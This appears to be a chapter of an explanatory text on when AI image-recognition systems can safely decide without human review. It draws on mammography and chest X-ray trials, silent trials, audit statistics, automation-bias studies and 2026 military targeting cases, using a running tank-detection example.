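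In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial model on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The model gave much lower scores to images from the Philips machine, so with a single cut-off for all three, it flagged 5% of the Philips images and 23% of the others. It found 66% of the cancers on the Philips machine and about 90% on the other two. The supplier had licensed the model for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference.

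A separate cut-off for the Philips machine raised the share of cancers found to 77%, still well below the other two. Both percentages are rough because there were only 35 cancers on that machine, and the improvement may be smaller in practice because Blum and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same images they used to measure the results. The model also ranked cancers less well on that machine, which changing the cut-off cannot fix. Blum and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to stop using a model on some machines.

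### Running the model before its labels count

The London study was a silent trial, also known as shadow mode, in which a model runs on live cases where people intend to use it but has no effect on how those cases are handled. Nobody treating the women saw the model's answers, so none of them was recalled because of it. A silent trial has an advantage over a test on stored images because the cases come from the current machines, staff and patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that also began with a silent trial and used the results to choose the software's settings.

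*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as precision, but far fewer described checking the model's answers against what was really wrong with the patients on site. There are no formal guidelines for running such trials. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, and that she hopes silent trials will become mandatory.

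A silent trial also has to last long enough to include enough patients. *The silent trial* advises hospitals to run one only if they see enough patients to finish in a reasonable time. The London trial ran for about two months and included 73 women whose cancers were found at screening, too few to tell whether the model did worse for any group. Kelly and colleagues estimate that detecting such a difference would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group.

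In the running example, 500 tanks appear in one day, more than the 300 needed to show a sensitivity of 99%. But a one-day trial covers only that day's weather. The commander could extend the trial through a winter, or let the model act alone only in conditions the trial has covered and return to full review at the first snow.

After a silent trial, people can hand decisions to the model in stages. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* makes the silent trial the second stage and, before the third, requires stress tests on deliberately difficult images, such as X-rays severely distorted by metal implants. For the tanks, the difficult images would show snow, smoke, wrecks and every decoy the army can obtain. The model could then start by clearing only the 3,600 lowest-scoring images a day, about one of which shows a tank. If that goes well for some months, it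 could move to the 6,100 images that the cost calculation allows.

### What an audit can catch, and when

A model's mistakes are harder to find once it acts alone. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiology departments normally check quality by comparing reports, and that there is nothing to compare when no radiologist has looked. Departments can't rely on complaints either, because people seldom report problems with medical devices.

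One substitute is to watch the model's output. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* does this for chest X-ray software with a cumulative sum chart. The chart keeps a running total that grows when the model reports a finding more often than expected, so small but persistent differences eventually push the total past a preset limit. In the tank example, a drop of 0.5 in every score would be obvious within a day, since the model would clear about 7,700 images instead of 6,100. But as with the 1,080 flags, a change in the output can mean either that the world has changed or that the model has failed. Also, disguising a few dozen tanks would hardly change the total.

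Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists also read a random sample of the X-rays that the model has called normal. Suppose analysts do the same with 5% of the 6,100 images that the tank model clears each day, which is 305 images, or about two and a half hours of work. Normally about 0.1% of the cleared images show tanks, so the analysts expect to find one or two over five days. They raise an alarm if they find six or more in that time.

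| Share of cleared images that show tanks | Tanks missed per day | Chance of an alarm in five days | Average number missed before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1% (normal)** | 6 | 0.5% | (false alarm) |
| **0.3%** | 18 | 31% | 300 |
| **1%** | 61 | 99.8% | 300 |
| **3%** | 183 | almost 100% | 900 |

If the error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the alarm almost always sounds at the end of the five days. By then the model has missed about 300 tanks, and the audit has found about 15 of them. If the rate rises only to 0.3%, each five-day count has a 31% chance of raising the alarm, so the alarm takes about 16 days on average to sound, and by then the model has again missed about 300 tanks.

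The analysts can catch a failure sooner by raising the alarm as soon as they find the sixth missed tank, rather than at the end of the five days. But a 5% audit finds only one missed tank in 20, so the model has missed about 120 by the time they find six. Raising the alarm at three would cut that to about 60, but the alarm would then go off in roughly one five-day period out of five when nothing was wrong. The only other way to catch a failure sooner is to check more images, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save.

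The analysts could concentrate on images just below the cut-off, where the model normally makes most of its mistakes. About four of the seven tanks it usually misses each day score between 0 and 0.36, as do only 1,340 of the trucks. But a tank under a new disguise can have any score, so at least part of the sample should be random.

These calculations also assume that the auditors are right. If they mistake 2% of trucks for tanks, they will report about six non-existent errors a day, and the alarm will sound constantly. So someone has to confirm each suspected tank, preferably with a better picture. If a disguise also fools the auditors, the alarm won't sound however many images they check.

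### When people should take over again

It is best to decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, because a commander who depends on the hours the model saves may be tempted to explain the alarm away. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a hospital can review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw a medical model whose performance has dropped, depending on the risk. For the tank model, the choice also depends on the cause. If the base rate has changed, only the odds need correcting. If all the scores have shifted, the model needs a new cut-off. New terrain or a new disguise usually means retraining, and people have to review the affected images until the retraining is finished.

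The commander shouldn't have to wait for an alarm to restore full review if the drones get new cameras, move to another region or start flying at a steeper angle. The commander knows about these changes the same day and can act before the model has missed anything. Kelly and colleagues recommend similar caution in screening, saying it isn't safe to assume that one cut-off will suit every site.

Checking every image takes 83 analyst-hours a day, while the review queue and the audit together take about 35. An army that has moved its spare analysts to other work therefore can't easily return to full review. After an alarm, someone should also check the images that the model cleared during the previous five days, which takes another 254 hours.

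There is little evidence on how well organisations do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few studies of how hospitals monitor, adjust and retire their models. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, also found few accounts of practical experience.

Audits suit decisions that people can reverse. If the model's labels only feed a count of vehicles, analysts can search the stored images, find most of the 300 missed tanks and correct the count a week late. If a convoy has already driven past some of those tanks, the correction may come too late. An audit helps even less when a "tank" label launches a missile. The model gives that label without review only two or three times a day, so a random 5% check would examine about one case a week, after the strike. Analysts could check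 every such label before launch, but then the model would no longer be acting alone.

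## Does human review catch the model's mistakes?

The cost calculations so far have assumed reviewers who never make a mistake. Real reviewers miss some wrong labels and overturn some right ones. Suppose a model is wrong about a fraction *e* of images, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong labels and overturns a fraction *f* of the right ones. After review, the share of wrong labels is

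$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

If the model mislabels 2% of images, and a reviewer corrects 50% of those errors (*c*) but overturns 1% of the correct labels (*f*), the error rate after review is 1.98%. Out of 10,000 images, the model gets 200 wrong. The reviewer corrects 100 of them but also overturns 98 correct labels, so 198 errors remain. At 30 seconds per image, the review takes 83 hours and reduces the number of errors by two.

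The table gives the error rate after review for other models and reviewers.

| Model's error rate | *c* = 50%, *f* = 1% | *c* = 90%, *f* = 1% | *c* = 90%, *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| **10%** | 5.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| **2%** | 1.98% | 1.18% | 0.30% |
| **0.1%** | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.11% |

A reviewer who catches only half the errors is still a great help with a weak model. With a model that errs once in 1,000 images, the same reviewer makes the error rate ten times higher. Review reduces errors only if

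$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

When the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one for review to reduce errors. At 2% the ratio is 49, and at 0.1% it is 999. Some reviewers may ignore the model's label and always use their own answer. The final error rate is then theirs, so analysts who are right 84% of the time, as in the Maven comparison, would leave 16% of labels wrong even if the model were perfect.

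The formula weights all errors equally, but in the running example a missed tank costs 200 and a truck treated as a tank costs 1,000. The daily review queue contains about 490 tanks and 3,400 trucks. If reviewers miss 5% of those tanks and mistake 1% of those trucks for tanks, they add about 25 missed tanks and 34 false alarms, which raises the total cost from 5,300 to about 44,000. If the same people reviewed all 10,000 images, the cost would be about 110,000, which is more than the 79,700 for no review at all. Sending people only the uncertain images is still the best of the three policies, largely because they see fewer trucks that they could mistake for tanks.

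### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should make them doubt it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were accurate throughout. Some students also had a computer that alerted them to important events but missed a few. These students responded correctly to 59% of the events the computer missed, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges.

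Professionals are also prone to accepting a model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

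If suggestions are wrong 30% of the time, putting these results into the formula gives the least experienced radiologists an error rate of about 38%, worse than the 30% they would get by accepting every suggestion. The most experienced would get about 29%, barely better than the suggestions alone. Analysts might do better with tanks and trucks, since telling whether a vehicle has a turret takes less judgement than choosing between two grades of suspicion.

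Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so the difference probably came from how often the radiologists expected to find cancer.

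This is a serious problem for anyone who wants people to double-check an accurate model. In the running example, analysts reviewing the 6,100 images that the model clears under the cost rule would come across a missed tank about once every seven hours.

A reviewer who sees only what the model saw may struggle with the same images. Suppose analysts catch 90% of the model's errors on clear images but only 20% when smoke covers the vehicle. If 70% of the model's errors involve smoke, the analysts catch 41% overall. Testing them only on clear images would therefore greatly overestimate *c*.

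Time pressure makes all of this worse. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes average one target every 86 seconds, though each target may have taken longer to review because many people may have shared the work. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

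Reviewers' skills may also fade with time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. But if the effect is real, the value of *c* measured in a reviewer's first month may be too high a year later.

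### When people ignore the machine

In an Australian experiment, mock AI labels made no clear difference to cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed each of 81 cadets 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, of a person approaching or walking past the cadets' supposed colleagues. The person carried either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. The on-screen label was right in some clips, wrong in others and absent from the rest.

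The first 54 cadets saw clear video. The labels had no significant effect on them, so the researchers darkened and blurred the video for the other 27, expecting them to rely on the labels more. The labels still had no significant effect. On the blurred clips, cadets decided correctly 69% of the time with right labels, 72% with wrong labels and 67% with none.

This is weak evidence that soldiers resist automation bias. About half of the labels were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. A model that is right 98% of the time would give them much less reason for distrust. The cadets also had plenty of time and only one person to judge. Each of those three percentages comes from only about 108 decisions, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

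On clear video, the cadets appear to have fired in about two-thirds of the clips, though only half showed a weapon. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot, because they report 96% correct decisions when the right choice was to hold fire and 69% when it was to shoot. But those figures fit the overall score of 78% only if they mean that 96% of decisions to hold fire and 69% of decisions to shoot were right. The two-thirds estimate follows from that reading.

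The paper's statistical model supports this reading. When the video was clear and the label was wrong, the estimated chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if the person held an oddly shaped camera. Cadets usually shot the person with the camera. Most were confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones. Reviewers like these would approve most false "weapon" labels on that camera even if they ignored the AI.

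### When do people and AI do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explaining the AI's answer or displaying its confidence made no significant difference.

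The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who are good at a task can apparently tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse than the AI too often overrule it when it is right. If that pattern holds for vehicles, human review will help least where the model is already more accurate than the analysts.

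The average is a limited guide to policy because an organisation may not know beforehand whether its people or its model will do better, and a combination that is less accurate overall can still be worth having if it prevents the most serious errors. Few of the experiments also divided the cases between people and AI in advance, as the two cut-offs do.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening that randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. These radiologists looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them.

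Radiologists in the AI group found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. Using AI didn't increase false positives, and it cut the reading work almost in half. In the final results, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet*, screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Every radiologist in the AI group followed the same reading order, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from that order. But the design avoids two of the problems above, because radiologists formed their own view before seeing the AI's marks, and a second radiologist read the images the AI rated most likely to show cancer.

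Even without AI, radiologists make diagnostic errors, at a usual rate of 3% to 6% according to Conti and colleagues. They also worry that a radiologist on a busy day might sign off a scan because the software found nothing. This is a hypothetical example from an opinion paper, but it is consistent with what Dratsch and colleagues measured.

### Four cases from 2026

The army officer in Manson's book was sceptical of Maven at first, but came to approve its detections with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that this officer, an artillery targeter, could tell little about why the software had flagged each item. Manson's account doesn't establish how many of the accepted detections were wrong, so the officer may have let few errors through. But if a reviewer accepts everything, *c* and *f* are both zero, and the error rate after review equals the model's.

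Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Their testimony is expert opinion and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors, but the experiments on automation bias support it.

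Two days later, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a report from that spring claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, explains that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format for an intelligence report, which made them look like any other report.

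Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. The AI was a language model working mainly from documents and intercepts, so the case can't be used to judge the accuracy of image recognition. It does illustrate two kinds of review, one by the analyst and the first readers, who let the error through, and one by the officials who caught it by going back to the evidence behind the report.

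Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but Keating also notes that CNN's report doesn't make clear exactly how the analyst used AI. Automation bias means discounting other evidence, and the published accounts don't establish whether the analyst had any. If the analyst simply failed to check the AI's output, that is a different fault and needs a different remedy.

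A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, including 123 children, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. An internal Pentagon inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Σγούρδου (2026), in *CNN*, a Greek summary of CNN's reporting, adds that US personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

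Maven helped the military organise that day's strikes, but Keating writes that its role in this strike is still in question and that the likely cause was outdated data fed into the system. Better image recognition would not have fixed that, because even a model that correctly identifies every building in a photograph is no help if the photograph is out of date or nobody looks at the result. A current image might have helped, whether a person or a model examined it.

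Better review might have prevented the strike, because there was apparently already evidence that something was wrong. If the accounts of the warnings and the note are accurate, Minab fits the definition of automation bias better than the ship does. But these are press accounts, partly of an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published, and they don't establish how much each cause contributed. People also make such mistakes without AI. Kraus notes that Maven played no part in the drone strike that killed ten civilians during the US withdrawal from Kabul.

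### Better review, or less reliance on it

One way to improve review is a blind second reading, in which an analyst labels the image without seeing the model's answer and another person settles any disagreement. Suppose the model and the analyst each mislabel 2% of 10,000 images and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 392 images and both mislabel only 4. If the person who settles the disagreements is also wrong 2% of the time, about 12 errors remain, compared with 200 for the model or the analyst alone.

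The benefit shrinks quickly if the model and the analyst find the same images difficult. If half of their errors coincide, about 104 errors remain. Blind reading also takes as long as working without a model, because a person looks at every image. A commander might therefore use it only for images flagged as tanks, but someone would have to mix in unflagged images, because an analyst who sees only flagged ones already knows the model's answer. Adding an equal number of unflagged images to the 1,400 flagged ones in the first section would double the work from 11.7 to 23.3 hours.

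Giving reviewers more time and better evidence would also improve review. Spending an hour checking each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran would take 125 people one eight-hour shift. Maven is used by 100,000 personnel, but few of them may have the right training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that as early as 2017 it was hard to find people to do it.

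The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, has also changed its software so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target, according to Keating. Software is well suited to detecting that a record is ten years old. But if both checks draw on the same faulty database, they can make the same mistake, and people may be more confident that the target is correct because two systems agree on it.

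The other response is to stop counting nominal review as a safeguard. If a commander accepts a model on the assumption that reviewers will catch 90% of its errors, and they catch only 20%, eight times as many errors get through as the commander planned for. Keating cites reports that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members, even though the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. In such a case it is safer to set *c* to zero and ask whether the model's own error rate is tolerable.

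Reviewers can still be worth keeping. Someone's closer look stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, and even an unreliable safeguard may prevent a disaster. Whether a person should have to approve lethal force is also a moral and legal question, so it can't be decided from the value of *c* alone. But an organisation that keeps reviewers for these reasons shouldn't use them to justify a less accurate model unless it has measured how many errors they catch.

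It can measure this by planting test cases. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. In the running example, someone could add 40 images with known wrong labels to the daily queue of 3,900, which would take reviewers an extra 20 minutes. Five days would produce 200 results, enough to estimate *c* to within about seven percentage points. The planted errors would also make mistakes less rare, which may keep reviewers alert.

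The estimate of *c* depends on which errors are planted. If most are clear pictures of trucks labelled "tank", reviewers will catch nearly all of them and the estimate will be too high, so the set should include images that fooled the model in use. For an accurate model, measuring *f* matters just as much, but it takes more work. Telling a reviewer who overturns 1% of correct labels from one who overturns 0.1% requires about 1,000 labels known to be correct.

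## Where do recognition systems already decide without a person?

If reviewers catch few of a model's mistakes, it may be better to remove some images from review and give people more time for the rest. Much of the public evidence comes from medical screening. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes software to read them. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply.

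### Twenty thousand mammograms without a reader

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a way to skip most of that reading in the AITIC trial (*Nature Medicine*, March 2026), which OncoDaily summarises in *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 came for routine screening in Córdoba, Spain. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist looking at them, and two radiologists read those that scored 8 to 10 with the software's help. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The researchers applied both strategies to every woman.

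| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Examinations that people read** | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| **Readings (two per examination)** | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| **Cancers found** | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| **Women recalled for more tests** | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| **Share of recalled women with cancer** | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut the reading work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women. That increase exceeded the 5% non-inferiority margin the researchers had set, so the strategy failed the test on recalls. The additional recalls, about 220 in all, led to 30 more cancers found and roughly 190 more false alarms.

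The failure on recalls doesn't count against leaving scans unread, because a scan that nobody reads can't lead to a recall. The extra recalls and the extra cancers must have come from the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read with the software's help. The two strategies found 252 cancers in total: 174 were found by both, 54 only by the AI strategy and 24 only by the standard one. Eleven of those 24 had scores of 7 or less, so no radiologist saw them under the AI strategy. Radiologists saw the other 13 but didn't recall the women. The AI strategy therefore missed 11 cancers by leaving scans unread, but found a net 41 more through the software's help with the remaining scans.

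*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like figures are 24 and 54. The AI strategy still has a clear advantage, but that result includes the software's help to radiologists reading high-scoring scans. If they had read those scans without help and recalled the same women as before, they would have found 187 cancers instead of 198, a fall of 5.6%, which is slightly more than the trial's margin.

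Whether missing 11 cancers is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to find them. In the standard strategy, radiologists made 39,834 readings of the low-scoring scans, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. In the AI strategy, they found one cancer for every 100 readings. Leaving the low-scoring scans unread implies that finding one more cancer is worth less than 3,600 readings. It may also make the remaining readings more accurate. One in every 47 examinations that radiologists read in the AI strategy had a known cancer, compared with one in 124 in the standard strategy, and the mammogram experiment in the last section suggests that people miss fewer cancers when cancers are more common.

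### What a trial with a backup can show

The researchers used both strategies on the same women, so differences between patients can't explain the results. It also meant that radiologists read every scan the software would have cleared. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists a single group of women whose scans all received a double reading both with and without Transpara. Radiologists in the standard strategy found the 11 cancers that the software would have cleared. In a programme without that backup, the 11 women would have received a normal result. Their cancers would have gone undetected until they caused symptoms or until the next screening two years later, and the programme wouldn't have known how many it had missed.

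The trial also can't count the cancers that both strategies missed, so 11 cancers among 19,917 unread scans, or 0.055%, is a minimum. Some of the missed cancers will appear between screenings, as interval cancers, but comparing their numbers requires a separate group of women for each strategy. Even if 11 were the full count, chance alone could mean a true rate as high as about 0.09%, based on the formula used earlier for tests with errors. The Swedish MASAI trial had separate groups, but a radiologist still read every low-risk scan, according to ecancer, so its results don't show what happens when nobody reads those scans.

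These figures are close to those of the tank model with its cost-based cut-offs, which decided 61% of images alone with an error of 0.11% among them. Transpara decided 64% alone with an error of at least 0.055%. Cancer is much rarer than tanks, though, which makes Transpara's error rate look better by comparison. Transpara would have cleared 4.4% of the known cancers, while the tank model clears 1.4% of the tanks.

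The average also combines two kinds of scan with different results. A little under half of the women had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, and the others had ordinary mammograms. Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis scans. That is a small sample, but an American study found a similar difference. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that a team at the University of California, Los Angeles ran a near-identical version of Transpara on about 31,500 stored examinations. With low-risk scans cleared, its sensitivity was 94% for ordinary mammograms and 89% for tomosynthesis, so it would have cleared about 6% and 11% of the cancers, respectively. A separate, stricter cut-off for tomosynthesis looks like an obvious precaution.

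The Los Angeles team concluded that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results without harming patients, but it assumed yearly screening. Women in Córdoba are screened every two years, so a missed cancer has twice as long to grow. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software in place before any programme leaves scans unread.

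Models have probably improved at this job. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, a 2019 feasibility study, tested different cut-offs on 2,652 stored examinations, a quarter of which showed cancer. One cut-off reduced reading by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers. A stricter one missed only 1% but reduced reading by only 17%. AITIC reduced reading more than the first cut-off and missed a smaller share of cancers, although the two sets of images are too different for a precise comparison.

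### Chest X-rays and the price of a strict cut-off

On chest X-rays from hospitals, a model can be extremely sensitive and still save little work. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial tool on stored images of 1,529 patients from four hospitals around Copenhagen. The tool, which was ChestLink according to AuntMinnie, labels an X-ray normal with high confidence or leaves it to a radiologist. Three chest radiologists determined what each image showed.

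ChestLink caught 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones, which is 7.8% of all the images. That share is low partly because the cut-off was strict and partly because the X-rays came from hospital patients, who are often ill. Since 72% of the X-rays were abnormal, even a perfect tool could have cleared only 28%.

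The high base rate of abnormal images also raised the error among accepted cases. ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.1%, but ten of the 130 images it cleared were abnormal, an error of 7.7%. Only one of the ten was critical. A tool with the same sensitivity would have a far lower error in breast screening, where few women have cancer.

Plesner and colleagues also found that the hospitals' own radiology reports mentioned only 72% of the abnormalities and 93.5% of the critical ones. The tool did much better by this measure, but the comparison may be a little unfair to the radiologists because the researchers judged the reports by their text. A radiologist who noticed an old, harmless scar and didn't write it down may have counted as having missed it.

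The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) article *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a second study by Plesner's group, on how strict the cut-off should be. The group adapted a commercial tool to give each X-ray a probability of showing something remarkable, then tried several cut-offs on images of 1,961 patients. The tool cleared 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays at a sensitivity of 98%, and 24.5% at a sensitivity of 99.9%.

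The looser cut-off clears about 410 X-rays, about 25 of them wrongly. The stricter one clears about 180, about one of them wrongly. With the stricter cut-off, radiologists would therefore have to read about 230 more X-rays to avoid 24 mistakes, or about ten per mistake. That is very little work compared with the 3,600 readings per cancer in Córdoba, even if many of the 24 findings are minor.

The tool had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports at these cut-offs, but its mistakes were on average more serious for the patient. The radiologist who graded the mistakes didn't know which were the tool's. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists knowing why the patient came in, which is information the tool doesn't have. He concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can replace one. The difference in severity is a problem for the standard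 that a model should be no worse than a person, because two readers can make the same number of errors and do different amounts of harm. The team also set the cut-offs using the same images it tested them on, and Plesner wants a test on new patients before hospitals use the method widely.

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) report a later silent trial that ran a different tool on live cases for a year, covering 63,083 adult chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites. The tool classified 12,422 of them (about 20%) as normal. For roughly 750 of these, the label taken from the radiologist's report was "abnormal". Experts reviewed the disagreements and found that 412 were mistakes by the language software that had turned the reports into labels. Among the rest, they identified 31 clinically significant misses, most of which involved findings that were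 subtle or partly hidden by other structures in the image.

Storey and colleagues put the miss rate at 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But the tool would have decided alone only on the 12,422 it called normal, and among those the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. Any findings that both the tool and the radiologist overlooked would raise it further. The researchers suggest only that radiologists could leave the X-rays it calls normal until last. Radiologists would still read every X-ray, but a patient with one of the 31 missed findings would have it reported late rather than missed.

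### An eye test with no specialist

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI allowed to work alone in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. A family doctor's practice can use it, and no clinician interprets the result.

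Michael Abràmoff and colleagues ran the trial behind that decision at ten primary care sites. They set targets in advance of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the system reached about 87% and 90%. The tank model in the first section is roughly as accurate, but people would not trust it with a missile.

The difference comes from what happens after each result. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eye before anyone treats it, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. A negative result means another test later, and the disease usually advances slowly enough for that test to help. The system misses about one case in eight. That would be a poor record for a specialist's examination, but many people with diabetes skip theirs, and the system is better than no examination.

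### What the licences cover

Permission to use a system is separate from a trial of it. In Europe, a medical device needs a CE mark, which shows that it complies with EU law.

| System | What it can decide alone | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| **IDx-DR** | Whether a retina shows diabetic retinopathy | FDA authorisation, April 2018 |
| **ChestLink** | That a chest X-ray is normal | CE mark, March 2022 |
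| **Vara** | That a screening mammogram is normal | CE mark, September 2026 |
| **Transpara (used in AITIC)** | Nothing | Reading aid only |

ChestLink has a Class IIb certificate, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, and so does Vara. MedTech Dive explains that this class indicates medium to high risk. In autonomous reporting, the software produces the final report with no doctor involved, according to *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* by Oxipit, ChestLink's developer.

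On 2 September, Vara (2026) announced a certificate for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist reads all remaining scans. The Next Web reports that the software can work without a radiologist only in organised screening, so a woman who has found a lump still sees one.

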